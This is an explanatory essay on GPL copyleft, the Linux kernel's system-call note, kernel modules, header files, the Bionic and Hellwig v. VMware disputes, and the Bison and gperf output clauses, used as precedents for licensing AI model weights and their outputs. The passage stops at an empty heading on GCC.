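# The GPL and the Linux system-call note as a model for licensing AI weights, and the legal status of model outputs

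## How copyleft works and what a released model consists of

The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is a copyright licence for software. Anyone may run a GPL program, study it, change it and pass it on. Whoever passes on a changed version must license that version under the GPL too and supply its source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit. This kind of condition is called copyleft. The Free Software Foundation, an American non-profit, published the first GPL in 1989. The best-known GPL program is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers state in a short attached note that programs which merely call on the kernel's services are not derivatives of it.

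Developers who release AI models for download must also choose terms, and most have borrowed a software licence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were under permissive licences in January 2026. These licences require little beyond keeping the notices intact. A copyleft licence for models would let people use the model freely but require them to share what they build from it on the same terms. Whether that could work depends partly on what copyright law counts as built from a model. That question is harder for models than for most programs, because people run a model to produce new text, code and pictures.

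### Permission with a condition

Section 106 of the American copyright statute, published in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, gives the copyright owner the exclusive rights to copy a work, to prepare derivative works from it, to distribute copies to the public and, for some kinds of work, to perform or display it. Violating any one of these rights is infringement. The House Report on the 1976 Act gives the example of a printer who infringes by making copies without selling them, and a retailer who infringes by selling copies without having made any. A licence is the owner's permission to do one or more of the things these rights cover.

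*The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk by Richard Fontana, an IBM lawyer who specialises in open-source licences. According to Fontana, programmers at first shared code freely because it was not obvious that copyright applied to software. When it became clear in the late 1970s that it did, owners could stop other people from changing and distributing their programs. The GPL was a response to that power and relies on the same power to work.

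The current text is the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), though Linux has stayed on version 2, from 1991. Under section 9 of version 3, nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a copy of the program. But only the licence gives an outsider permission to change or distribute the program, so anyone who does either without accepting the terms infringes copyright. The author doesn't have to show that anybody clicked "I agree". Chae and colleagues likewise describe open-source licences in general as one-sided grants of permission that are enforceable without any act of assent.

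The main conditions apply when somebody "conveys" a copy, which the licence defines as doing anything that enables others to make or receive copies. The distributor must then license the entire work under the GPL to everyone who gets a copy, and must mark any changes. The distributor must also supply the "corresponding source", which is all the source code needed to build, install, run and modify the program, including the scripts that control those steps. The distributor may not add restrictions, such as a royalty on further copies. Recipients get their permission directly from the original authors, so it does not depend on the distributor.

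Version 3 of the GPL defines "modifying" a work as copying from it or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission. The licence's conditions therefore don't bind anyone whose use of the work needs no such permission. This seldom matters for ordinary programs, since courts accept that source code is copyrightable, but it could matter a great deal for weights, because nobody has settled whether copyright protects them at all.

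### A company changes a GPL program

A retailer that downloads a GPL stock-keeping program, adds a sales-forecasting feature and installs the result in its two hundred shops has no obligations to anyone under the licence as a result. Section 2 lets a licensee make, run and copy works that it does not convey, without conditions. A licensee can be an organisation, so copies that stay inside the company have not been conveyed to another party. The retailer can also give the code to an outside contractor, provided that the contractor works on it exclusively for the retailer and makes no copies of the retailer's material outside that relationship.

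A year later the retailer starts selling the program to other shops. It may charge whatever it likes, but every buyer must be able to get the source of the whole program, including the forecasting feature, under the GPL. Any buyer may then give the program away. The retailer has no duty to publish the code or to send its improvements back to the original author. If it ships an independent payroll program on the same disk, the disk counts as an "aggregate" under the licence, and the GPL does not extend to the payroll program.

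If the retailer sells the program but withholds the source code, it still owns the forecasting code it wrote. Under section 103 of the US statute (also on govinfo), copyright in a derivative work covers only what the later author added. But the retailer has distributed the original author's code without permission, which is infringement and ends its rights under the GPL. A first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the author's notice regains the licence permanently.

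The retailer could also avoid the problem by letting other shops use the program through a website instead of shipping them copies. Under version 3, interaction over a network without the transfer of a copy does not count as conveying, so those shops have no claim to the source. Brockmeier reports that Fontana describes this as a loophole that makes GPL software equivalent to permissively licensed software whenever someone offers it as a service.

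The Affero GPL (AGPL) addresses that loophole by requiring anyone who runs a modified version as a network service to offer its users the source. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is weaker than the GPL, and the Foundation wrote it mainly for libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call. A program under any licence can use an LGPL library as long as the library, with any changes, stays under the LGPL and users can swap in their own version of it. Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 let recipients put the code into a closed product if they keep the notices in place.

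None of these licences binds the copyright owner, who can sell the same code on closed terms to customers who would rather not share their changes. Fontana regards this "dual licensing" as a form of control that the GPL created by accident, because only the owner can sell an exemption from the licence's duties, even though everyone has its freedoms.

### What counts as derived

Section 101 of the US copyright statute, as published on govinfo, defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, musical arrangements, film versions and abridgements, and the definition also covers any other form in which someone may recast, transform or adapt a work.

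That does not cover every work with an earlier work somewhere in its history. According to the House Report on govinfo, a new work must incorporate a portion of the earlier one in some form to infringe. A detailed commentary on a work, or a piece of music inspired by a novel, normally would not. It is therefore not enough that the new work would not exist without the earlier one. A model's output depends on the model in this way, but it may contain no part of the model.

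European law uses different words from American law. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), on computer programs, reserves to the owner the reproduction of a program in whole or in part, its translation, adaptation, arrangement or other alteration, and its distribution to the public. Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* likewise reserves copying and "adaptation", and it applies to any substantial part of a work, taken directly or indirectly. For a program, adaptation means an arrangement, an altered version or a translation, which expressly includes converting it into another computer language. For a novel, it means only a translation, a dramatisation, or a version that tells the story mainly in pictures. A British court therefore asks whether someone copied a substantial part or made one of the listed adaptations, while an American court can ask the more open-ended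 question of whether the new work is derivative. Version 3 of the GPL defines its terms by the applicable copyright law, so the same licence can cover slightly different things in different countries.

Copyright also does not protect ideas. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, states that copyright covers the expression of an idea or fact, but not the underlying procedures, systems and methods of operation, or facts such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. In the 1970s, some people worried that copyright in programs would become ownership of the methods inside them. In response, the House Report on govinfo states that copyright protects the programmer's expression but not the processes in the program. The European Union directive likewise does not protect the ideas behind a program,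 including those behind its interfaces, and it lets a lawful user observe and test a running program to work those ideas out.

A rival who copies the code for the retailer's forecasting feature and renames the variables has taken expression. If another rival learns that the feature averages the last eight weeks of sales, counting recent weeks more heavily, and writes new code to do that, it has taken only an idea and has no obligations under the original's licence, whatever the terms. Copyleft therefore does not stop anyone from building an independent program that does the same job.

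### The parts of a model

The models at issue are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the function 2x + 5 as an example. Its structure is ax + b, and its parameters are a = 2 and b = 5. With different parameters, the same structure produces different outputs from the same inputs. A modern network has billions of parameters, usually called weights.

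A complete release of a language model would contain:

- the architecture, which is the structure (the counterpart of ax + b) in the form of program code;
- the weights, one or more files of numbers that fill in the structure;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into words or pieces of words called tokens, gives each a number, and turns numbers back into text at the end;
- the inference code, which loads the weights into the architecture and runs inputs through it;
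- the training code, which set the weights, along with its settings;
- the training data, usually after other code has filtered it and removed duplicates.

People categorize the parts of a released model differently. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists tokenizers under data-processing code and the architecture under training code.

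Because of these differences, one licence may not suit every part of a released model. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) treats the architecture as code, which must carry an open-source software licence, and the weights as data, which should carry an open data licence in a separate file. On that view, Apache 2.0 and MIT, which developers commonly apply to weights, are the wrong licences for them.

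Using a model doesn't require all six parts. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists the architecture, the weights and the inference code as the minimum. A language model also needs its tokenizer. Code is much less useful without the weights. When Meta first released code for its LLaMA model, it withheld the weights, so an outsider who wanted a working copy would have needed the data and computing power to train one.

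Most releases include little more than the minimum. Chae and colleagues call such models open-weight rather than open-source because the training code and data stay private. Fontana regards the training data as the missing source code and considers it openwashing to call such models "open". Some releases include more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of models, has its weights and its training and evaluation code under Apache 2.0, and its developers identify the version they used of every training dataset, all of which are public.

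### From training to output

Training sets the values of the weights. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the weights start as random numbers, and the network's first outputs are meaningless. The training code then runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the expected one, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces a weight w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

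The function ax + b is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a starts at 1 and b at 0, and the first example is that x = 3 should give 11. The function gives 3 instead. If L is the square of the difference and η is 0.01, one step changes a to 1.48 and b to 0.16, and the function then gives 4.6. If a second example is that x = 1 should give 7, and the steps alternate between the two examples many times, the values settle at a = 2 and b = 5. The function then gives 25 for x = 10, which was in neither example. The examples determined the values of a and b, but nobody chose those values and neither one records an example.

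A language model learns in the same way from stretches of text, where the expected output is the next token. Unlike in the toy case, a network with billions of weights can retain some passages from its training data closely enough for a user to extract them. Researchers call this retention memorisation.

Inference means running the finished function on a prompt. The tokenizer turns the prompt into numbers, and the inference code runs them through the architecture without changing the weights. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The code picks a token, adds it to the text so far and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. It never copies the file of weights into the answer, but the prompt is part of the input at every round, so a model can easily repeat or rework long passages that the user pasted in.

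### Three questions about an output

Lawyers and developers often ask whether an output is "a derivative work" without naming the earlier work they have in mind. There are three candidates, each with a different person behind the claim:

- Is the output derived from the weights? If so, the model's developer would have a say over what users make with it, and a copyleft licence on the model might reach every essay and program that came out.
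- Is it derived from the training data? Here the claim belongs to whoever wrote the material, for example a songwriter whose lyrics the model reproduces.
- Is it derived from material in the prompt? Then the claim belongs to the owner of whatever the user supplied.

The answers can differ for a single output. Suppose a programmer downloads a model under Apache 2.0, pastes in a GPL program written in C, and asks for a close conversion into Rust. The Rust code contains none of the model's weights, and it may contain nothing recognisable from any particular work in the training data. It is still very probably an adaptation of the C program, because British law lists conversion between computer languages as a form of adaptation. The model's permissive licence does not change this. As Chae and colleagues point out, such a licence does not cover rights in training data or prompts, and the holders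 of those rights may still assert them. To distribute the Rust version, the programmer needs permission from the owner of the C program, and the GPL gives that permission only on its own terms.

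## The Linux kernel's note on system calls

The Linux kernel comes with a licence file called COPYING. For most of the kernel's history, this file opened with a short note from Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, followed by the text of GPL version 2. The note is reproduced as *Linux Syscall Note* in SPDX, a standard catalogue of open-source licence terms. In it, Torvalds states that the kernel's copyright does not cover "user programs that use kernel services by normal system calls". He considers this "normal use of the kernel", which does not make a program a "derived work". User programs are everything that runs on top of the kernel, such as web browsers. On Torvalds's reading, their developers can choose any licence.

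### What happens in a system call

The kernel controls the disk, the network and the memory, and ordinary programs cannot touch these directly. A program that wants to save the word "hello" in a file has to ask the kernel to do it. On a typical PC the request goes like this:

1. The program puts a number that identifies the service (1 for "write") into one of the processor's registers, which are small storage slots. It puts the arguments into other registers: which open file to use, where in memory the text starts, and how many bytes to write.
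2. The program executes a special instruction. The processor switches into kernel mode, in which it may use the hardware, and jumps to an address that the kernel chose beforehand.
3. The kernel looks up service number 1 in a table, checks the arguments, and copies the five bytes out of the program's memory on their way to the disk.
4. The kernel leaves the result in a register (here 5, the number of bytes written) and switches the processor back. The program carries on from its next instruction.

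A program that makes a system call gets back only a number. The kernel's code stays in the kernel's own memory, and the file the programmer distributes contains none of it. Edge (2011), in *Has Bionic stepped over the GPL line?*, calls the boundary between the kernel and the program "quite clear", because a program can cross it only with a special instruction. A program that only makes system calls incorporates no part of the kernel, so it would probably not be a derivative work under American law even if Torvalds had never written the note.

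### The date and the wording

inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, an article from a French open-source consultancy, dates the note to 1992. The kernel's release history points to 1993. In September 1992, Torvalds (1992), in *Linux-0.97.3*, remarked that the project had switched to the GPL several months earlier and was only now including the licence text. The note came with the release of 17 July 1993. Torvalds (1993), in *Linux-0.99.11*, lists it among the changes and adds, apparently as the reason, that people were "starting to find Linux more and more interesting".

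The wording then hardly changed for seven years. FUNET's *patch-2.0.35 linux/COPYING* (1998), an archived comparison of two releases, shows that the developers changed only one letter of the December 1993 file, capitalizing "linux". The 1998 note covers system calls, then states that the Free Software Foundation owns the text of the GPL, while the kernel belongs to Torvalds "and others who actually wrote it". It does not mention versions of the GPL.

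In September 2000 Torvalds added a paragraph making version 2 of the GPL the only valid version for the kernel, unless an author explicitly states otherwise. Torvalds (2000), in *Linux-2.4.0-test8*, explained that he had heard talk of a version 3 that would license only "well-behaved" parties, and that he might not agree with such limits. The present wording, "v2, not v2.2 or v3.x or whatever", replaced his first attempt a year later and appears in FUNET's *patch-2.4.11-dontuse linux/COPYING* (2001).

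The new paragraph may have changed people's rights, because GPL version 2 lets recipients choose any published version of the license if the program doesn't name one. Torvalds wrote that he wanted to remove that ambiguity for his own code. He does not think the older paragraph on system calls changes anyone's rights.

### Exception or interpretation

An exception changes a licence's terms to permit something they would otherwise forbid, while an interpretation only states how the owner reads the existing terms. If the owner dropped an exception from later releases, users of those releases would lose a permission, whereas dropping a correct interpretation would lose them only some reassurance.

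The kernel project now describes the note as an exception. The *Linux kernel licensing rules* in its documentation refer to "an explicit syscall exception", and SPDX also lists the note as an exception. Torvalds (2003) rejected that description in *Linux GPL and binary module exception clause?*, a December thread on the kernel developers' mailing list. He wrote that the note only marks a border of what is clearly a derived work. User programs fall outside that border, he argued, so the kernel's licence "just doesn't matter" to them.

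Larry McVoy, a developer at the software company BitMover, objected that the GPL doesn't allow anyone to extend it, so the note would be invalid if it added to the licence. Torvalds answered that the note was "neither a license nor a contract". He said it was a copyright holder's statement of a limit that he would never contest in court, and that it had legal force through estoppel, a doctrine that can prevent people from going back on a statement after others have relied on it.

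Treating the note as an interpretation answers McVoy's objection about adding to the licence, but an interpretation can be wrong, whereas a permission holds even if a judge rejects the owner's view of copyright. inno3 concedes that a judge could disagree with the licensor's reading. Estoppel would then protect a company that had relied on the note from claims by Torvalds, but it is less obvious that it would protect the company from claims by anyone else.

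### One signature and thousands of owners

Torvalds signed the note alone, but thousands of people hold copyright in parts of the kernel. McVoy pointed out in his reply that Torvalds had written only a small amount of the code, and that being the leader did not mean he spoke for everyone. Torvalds had conceded much the same about the version paragraph in 2000, when he wrote that code by others was under "their discretion". Alan Cox, another leading kernel developer, used that discretion in *GPL version, "at your option"?* (Cox, 2004), where he asked Torvalds to record in COPYING or another file that all of Cox's code was under version 2 "or later".

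There are two replies to McVoy. First, if a user program isn't a derivative of the kernel, none of the kernel's owners has a claim against the program's author, so it doesn't matter who signed. Second, developers who joined after July 1993 sent their code to a project whose licence file already carried the note. In the current file, Torvalds states that all contributions to the kernel are subject to that file. A contributor who sued the maker of a user program would have to explain why they had accepted it.

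The second reply is weaker for code from before July 1993 and for code copied into Linux from another GPL program, because the people who wrote it may never have seen the note, let alone agreed to it.

### Larry Wall's note on Perl

Larry Wall, who created the programming language Perl, published a reading of the GPL alongside his program before Torvalds did. The program was an interpreter, which runs scripts that users write in Perl. Wall (1991), in *Perl Kit, Version 4.0*, offers the interpreter under either the GPL or his own Artistic License. For people who choose the GPL, he gives what he calls "my interpretation", which is that no Perl script falls under the GPL unless its author puts it there.

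Wall goes further than Torvalds. Programmers can extend the interpreter by linking their own compiled C code into it to form one program. Wall states that this code does not automatically fall under the GPL either, provided that it only adds subroutines and variables and does not stop the interpreter from running standard Perl scripts. He regards this as the moral equivalent of writing the subroutines in Perl, and so another way of giving the program input. He allows people to sell the combined file as a proprietary product if they also provide or offer Perl's source code.

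The part about scripts is easy to defend, since a script need not contain any of the interpreter. The part about linked code is harder to defend, because the combined file does contain Perl, and GPL version 1 (the version Wall named) would ordinarily cover a work that contains the program. That part reads more like a permission than an interpretation. Wall was in a better position than Torvalds to give permission, because Perl's 1991 copyright notice names only him, whereas Torvalds's note mentions other owners. Perl has since acquired other owners too, but *Perl Licensing*, the project's official page on the subject, still carries Wall's interpretation in the first person.

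### Kernel modules

A kernel module is code, often a device driver, that the kernel loads into itself while running. The module shares the kernel's memory and calls the kernel's internal functions directly, without the mode switch that a system call involves. Many hardware makers want to keep their drivers' source code secret, and some have hoped that the note would let them.

In the 2003 thread, Jason Kingsland argued that the wording was loose enough for anyone to call a module a "user program" and any interface in the kernel's header files a "normal system call". Torvalds replied that a system call is a technical term with an unambiguous definition, and does not mean "any random function". Torvalds's argument is stronger, because an ordinary function call inside the kernel skips the special instruction in step 2.

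That leaves modules to the general law on derivative works. Torvalds called a module "a derived work of the kernel by default", though its author could try to prove otherwise from the history of its development. He thought anything written with Linux in mind was at least partly derived, and anything that manipulates the kernel's fundamental internal behaviour clearly was. He was less sure about drivers from other operating systems. The Andrew File System began on other Unix systems and was later adapted to Linux, and he was willing to tell its developers that he did not consider it derived.

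Copyright law is concerned with what an author took from another work, not with whether the author wrote "with Linux in mind". A company could write a Linux driver from scratch and copy very little of the kernel into it, so Torvalds's presumption is stricter than the American definition seems to be. McVoy also warned that a broad theory of derivation could be used against Linux. SCO, a company with claims to Unix, was then asserting rights over Linux code, and kernel developers could hardly argue that an interface limited the reach of Unix licences but not that of the GPL.

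The owners also disagree with each other. Torvalds described himself as softer than many, and he accepted some closed modules, including one from the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, as long as the company bore the burden of proving that its module was acceptable. *Stirrings in the Kernel Module Debate* (Meeker, 2012) quotes Cox as writing that he had "never given permission" for anyone to use his code in a combined or derivative work with closed parts, though Cox allowed that a closed module might sometimes be compatible with the licence. So a company with a closed driver cannot rely on Torvalds's tolerance alone.

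The kernel's code reflects part of this dispute. A module can use a kernel function only if the kernel "exports" the function's name, or symbol. Developers can export a symbol to all modules or, with a marker called EXPORT_SYMBOL_GPL, only to modules that declare a GPL-compatible licence. If a module declares itself proprietary, the kernel will not link it to the restricted symbols. The Linux kernel documentation's *EXPORT_SYMBOL_GPL()* section explains that the marker implies a function is an internal matter and "not really an interface".

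Torvalds called the marker documentation and "a big cluehint". Since the kernel is under the GPL, anybody may delete the restriction from their own copy, but doing so doesn't make a module that needs the function any less derivative. Viro (2015), another senior developer, pointed out in *Extend use case for EXPORT_SYMBOL_GPL()* that the marker is useless to anyone who thinks all modules are derivative. Developers also apply it inconsistently. In a 2018 maintainers' discussion, recorded in *Dan Williams: EXPORT_SYMBOL_GPL*, Williams asked for better guidance on when to use it, and Dave Airlie worried that overuse had weakened the legal signal.

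### Header files

Some kernel text can enter a user program when the programmer builds it, although no kernel code enters the program while it runs. To make a system call, a program needs the number of the service, the layout of the data it passes, and the values of certain constants. The kernel's developers keep this information in header files, and a compiler reads a header's contents into any program that includes it. Most of these contents are bare facts, such as the number 1 for "write". Some headers also contain inline functions, short pieces of working code that can end up inside the finished program.

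Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, gave the foundation's view in *Gauntlet Set NOW!* (January 2003). He wrote that using structure definitions, constants and simple macros (named snippets that the compiler expands) is not enough to make a derivative work. Making one would take "a substantial amount of code" from inline functions or long macros. Jeff Garzik, a kernel developer, replied that this didn't necessarily solve the problem for Linux, because its inline functions are often fairly "smart" pieces of code.

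In the December 2003 thread, Torvalds recalled that he wrote the note partly because of worries about headers in user programs, and claimed that it covers them. But the note mentions only system calls, and this gap became a problem when the kernel's developers reorganised their licence files. In *LICENSES: Add Linux syscall note exception*, Gleixner copied the note into its own file and added a usage guide, with instructions for developers to attach the note to the headers meant for user programs "so they can be included" in programs that are not under the GPL.

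Orivej Desh (2020) complained in *Confusing Usage-Guide in LICENSES/exceptions/Linux-syscall-note* that the guide gave the note a meaning that its text doesn't have. Desh believed that Torvalds shared Stallman's view that ordinary headers need no permission, and had written the note on that basis. Thomas Gleixner had instead treated the note as a relaxation of the GPL. Desh wanted lawyers to check whether the note grants anything that GPL version 2 does not. If it doesn't, Desh argued, the project could delete it. Otherwise, it should apply to the whole kernel rather than to selected headers.

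The two readings agree on a header full of constants but differ on one with a long inline function. Under Stallman's reading, a program that includes the function may become a derivative and fall under the GPL, while under Gleixner's the owners have permitted its use. Desh is right about the wording, but Torvalds's account of why he wrote the note supports Gleixner's result.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, answered that a few people were slowly working on making this more obvious, but that it was a low priority. Two years later, in *UAPI syscall exception interpretation*, Muhammad Ali (2022) asked whether a program with one standard header and a few hundred lines of his own code could be entirely under a licence of his choice. Kroah-Hartman told him to contact a lawyer. When Ali complained that nothing had changed since 2020, Kroah-Hartman offered to put any lawyer who had trouble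 with the wording in touch with others who could explain it.

### The Bionic dispute

The argument about headers reached a much larger audience in 2011, because it concerned Google's Android phones. Most programs make system calls through a standard C library, and Google had written one called Bionic to keep the GPL out of Android's user programs. Google used scripts to strip the comments, including the copyright notices, from copies of about 750 of the kernel's header files and to add a message that the result "contains no copyrightable information".

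Raymond Nimmer, a law professor, and Edward Naughton, a lawyer in private practice, doubted this. The Register's *Google's 'clean' Linux headers* (2011) reports Naughton's two main arguments. He argued that macros and inline functions require creativity, since a programmer can write them in different ways, and that copyright can protect the selection and organisation of the files even if it protects no single line. Naughton also feared that, if Google was right, anyone could strip the GPL from the kernel's headers and use them to make a closed version of Linux.

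Edge replied that the widely used GNU C library also processes the kernel's headers to produce its own, so the objection would apply to almost every Linux program. He found a couple of inline functions in Bionic that reorder the bytes of a number, and granted that copyright might protect them. But there might be only one efficient way to write those functions on a given processor, in which case they would be purely functional.

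In *Questioning The Original Analysis On The Bionic Debate*, Bradley Kuhn (2011), a prominent enforcer of the GPL, declined to say whether Google had infringed. He objected that nobody had done the line-by-line comparison that Naughton himself considered necessary. He also thought the fear of a closed Linux was misplaced. If Google was right, it had only extracted the facts that any C library needs, as other libraries had before. If it was wrong, Kuhn would bet 1,000 to 1 that it could fix the problem easily. Torvalds called Naughton's claims "totally bogus".

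Kuhn answers the alarm about a closed Linux but leaves open whether those few functions were protected. That would depend on details neither side had examined.

### Hellwig v. VMware

One case gave a court the chance to decide how far the GPL reaches inside a kernel. VMware sells ESXi, which lets one computer run several operating systems at once. ESXi is built around a closed-source program called vmkernel. VMware modified drivers and other parts of Linux and combined them into a component called vmklinux, so that ESXi could use Linux drivers. It published the source of vmklinux but not of vmkernel. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg with support from the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit.

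According to *Report from the VMware GPL court hearing* (2016), written by a former kernel developer who attended, the two components link together when ESXi runs and share the same memory. The judges stated that if the components were one program, VMware's use outside the GPL's terms would infringe Hellwig's rights. According to The IPKat's *VMware GPL case is back in court* (2019), VMware responded that vmklinux was a separate "interoperability module" that communicated through a stable interface. VMware also argued that Hellwig lacked standing to sue.

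The case depended on Hellwig's own share of the code. Many developers had edited, moved and rewritten the same lines of Linux, so he could not claim a whole file as his own work. VMware claimed that perhaps 1% of the Linux code in ESXi was his. The court dismissed the case in 2016. Peterson's *GPL enforcement action in Hellwig v. VMware dismissed, with an appeal expected* explains that Hellwig had not identified which lines in VMware's product were his. The judges discussed the GPL but reached no conclusion on it.

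The appeal court also dismissed the case in February 2019. Hellwig (2019), in *Press Release*, called the court's standard of proof "extraordinarily high" and decided not to take the case further. Software Freedom Conservancy's *VMware Suit Concludes in Germany* (2019) reports that VMware had meanwhile announced that it would remove vmklinux. Neither court decided whether vmkernel was a derivative of Linux. Scott Peterson, a lawyer at Red Hat, doubted that a decision would have settled other disputes. It would have depended heavily on how VMware built this product. Copyright law also differs between countries, and a German judgment does not bind later courts as an American or British precedent can.

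The case did not test the system-call note, because vmklinux ran inside VMware's kernel. But the ruling on proof is relevant to McVoy's worry about the other owners. If a kernel developer rejected the note and sued the maker of a user program in Germany, the developer would first have to identify their own code in that program. A program that only makes system calls contains none of the developer's code, except perhaps from a header.

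### Why companies rely on the note

According to inno3, no court has ruled on Torvalds's note or Wall's, yet companies have relied on both for decades. inno3 argues that a published interpretation shifts the burden of argument, and the risk of a lawsuit, onto anyone who wants to contradict it while using the same licence. For Linux, that would most likely be a kernel developer suing over a user program, who would have to dispute a statement at the head of the project's own licence file.

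Hardly anyone wants the GPL to cover ordinary programs that run on Linux. Even Kuhn, who thinks that it applies to every driver in the kernel, was "quite sure" that no one expected or sought that. He traces this to Stallman's decision, at the start of the GNU project, to let closed programs run on the system. The project supplied much of the software around the kernel, and its C library is under the LGPL for the same reason. Developers of closed programs therefore had a lawful way to support Linux that did not depend on Torvalds's note alone, and the kernel's developers wanted them to use it. Edge suggests that this freedom is one reason for Linux's popularity.

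The note is also easy to apply. An engineer can usually tell whether a program runs outside the kernel without asking a lawyer what "derivative" means. Makers of closed-source drivers have no similarly clear rule. Even after decades of messages from Torvalds, they still have to judge each module by its history and by how much of the kernel it uses.

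## What the GPL says about a program's output: Bison and GCC

The GPL has a rule for output produced by running a program. That rule is a closer precedent for a model's outputs, such as a poem or a piece of code, than the system-call note, which concerns separate programs that run on top of the kernel. The rule is also part of the licence, so everyone who releases code under the GPL has adopted it, and McVoy's objection that one person cannot speak for all the owners does not apply.

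### The two output clauses

Section 0 of version 2, which SPDX reproduces as *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, does not restrict running a program. The licence covers the program's output "only if its contents constitute a work based on the Program", and this test is "independent of having been made by running the Program". A work based on the program is the program itself or a derivative work under copyright law, which the licence explains as a work containing all or part of the program, possibly modified or translated. Whether an output qualifies "depends on what the Program does".

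Version 3 has a shorter rule in section 2, under which the licence covers a program's output "only if the output, given its content, constitutes a covered work". A covered work is the unmodified program or a modified version of it. Modifying here means copying from or adapting the program in a way that requires copyright permission.

Under both versions, whether the GPL covers a program's output depends on the output's content. A novelist who writes a book in a GPL word processor has no obligations under the licence, because the book contains none of the word processor. If a programmer uses the word processor to open its own source code and save it under a new name, the GPL covers the saved file as it would any other copy.

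Both clauses state where the owner's rights end, as Torvalds says his note does. Neither grants a permission that copyright law would otherwise withhold. But the Free Software Foundation has twice had to grant such permission, for tools that copy part of themselves into their output.

### Bison and its skeleton

Bison is a GNU program that writes parsers. A parser takes a line of text such as "2 + 3 * 4" and works out its structure, in this case that the multiplication comes first. Compilers need parsers, and so do database tools that accept typed commands. To make one with Bison, a programmer writes a grammar, which is a list of rules such as "two expressions with a plus sign between them are also an expression". Each rule can have an action, a fragment of code to run when the rule applies (here, adding the two values). Bison turns the grammar into a source file with three ingredients:

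- tables of numbers, which Bison calculates from the rules;
- the programmer's actions, copied from the grammar;
- a skeleton, which is the code that reads the input, looks up each step in the tables and runs the right action.

Bison's developers wrote the skeleton, and Bison copies it into every parser it generates. The skeleton is practically the same in a pocket calculator as in a database product.

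John Gilmore, a programmer who had worked with the Foundation, described the consequence a year before the first GPL came out, when he answered a question on a programming newsgroup. He wrote in *How the GNU copyright applies to output of language translators* (Gilmore, 1988) that anything made with Bison had to be freely distributable, because the output included "a literal copy of a parser" under GNU's copyright. The tables were not under that copyright, so a programmer could write a replacement for the skeleton and distribute the rest of Bison's output on any terms.

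The manual for version 1.23, from December 1993, still allowed Bison grammars to be used only in free software. It expressed little sympathy for people who complained, since they were "planning to be uncooperative toward the rest of the world". But it acknowledged that different terms might encourage computer companies to use the GNU system. The Foundation wanted to wait until that system was complete, because it could not take back a permission once given.

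The Foundation changed the terms with version 1.24, in May 1995. Stallman (1995), in *Rewrite "Conditions for Using Bison"*, replaced the old passage with one explaining that the restriction on Bison's output had followed from putting all of Bison's source code under the GPL and had never been a special policy. The Foundation had concluded that the restriction did little to encourage people to make other software free. Under the new permission, reproduced in SPDX's *Bison exception 1.24*, when Bison copies the skeleton into an output file, "you may use that output file without restriction".

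This permission applied only to C parsers of a common type known as LALR(1). According to *Conditions for Using Bison* in GNU's current manual, it did not cover other parsers until version 2.2, which GNU Bison's *Bison News* (2006) dates to 19 May 2006. The wording also changed. The new text, shown beside the old in Eggert's *Switch to Bison 2.2 special-exception language in the copyright notice* (2006), lets people distribute a larger work containing the skeleton on terms of their choice, provided that the work "isn't itself a parser generator using the skeleton".

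For the common C parsers, then, the terms of version 2.2 were slightly stricter than "without restriction". The Foundation presumably wanted to prevent anyone from building a closed rival to Bison out of Bison's own skeleton. Some model licences similarly restrict the use of outputs to train other models, but Bison's limit has a firmer basis in copyright because it applies only to rivals that copy the skeleton.

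### Computer Associates v. Quest

An American court considered the Bison exception in 2004. Computer Associates had accused a competitor, Quest Software, of copying a database program whose parser came from Bison 1.25. Quest answered that Computer Associates was violating the GPL by claiming copyright in a program that contained Bison code.

In *Computer Associates International v. Quest Software, Inc.* (2004), Judge Moran rejected this argument. He treated the parser's source code as Computer Associates' own creation and quoted the exception from Bison 1.24. Nobody had shown that the programmers used an older version, so the company was free to use the output files even though they contained some of Bison's code. He granted a preliminary injunction against Quest.

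Press reports presented this as a ruling on how far the GPL reaches. Phil Albert, a patent attorney writing in LinuxInsider, disagreed because the Foundation had given separate permission for these files and the judge did not need to interpret the GPL. Albert added that even if Computer Associates had breached the GPL, that would have been a matter for the owner of the GPL code, and Quest would still have infringed.

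Albert's reading is safer. Moran wrote that Bison's output was not subject to the GPL's restrictions, but by the Foundation's account this would have been wrong for a parser generated by version 1.23. He also mistakenly described GPL programs as released into the public domain, when the licence depends on copyright.

### Seven lines of gperf

Some GNU tools copy so little of their own code into their output that they need no exception. One is gperf, which takes a fixed list of words and generates code to look them up quickly. *The Copyright of the Output*, a page of the gperf manual, says the output contains only about seven lines of gperf's source. It considers this too little to be significant, so the output is not a work based on gperf and the GPL does not apply to it.

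The output contains essentially all of the user's input file, so the manual treats it as a derivative work of the input. Under most software licences, the output therefore has the same licence and owner as the input. So the output of a GPL program can be a derivative work of the input without being a derivative of the program, and its status then depends on whoever owns the input.

Neither the gperf manual nor the GPL gives a number of lines at which copying becomes significant. The Foundation treats seven lines as too few and a "sizable piece" of Bison as enough, but a tool that copied fifty lines would be harder to classify.

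### GCC and the eligible compilation process

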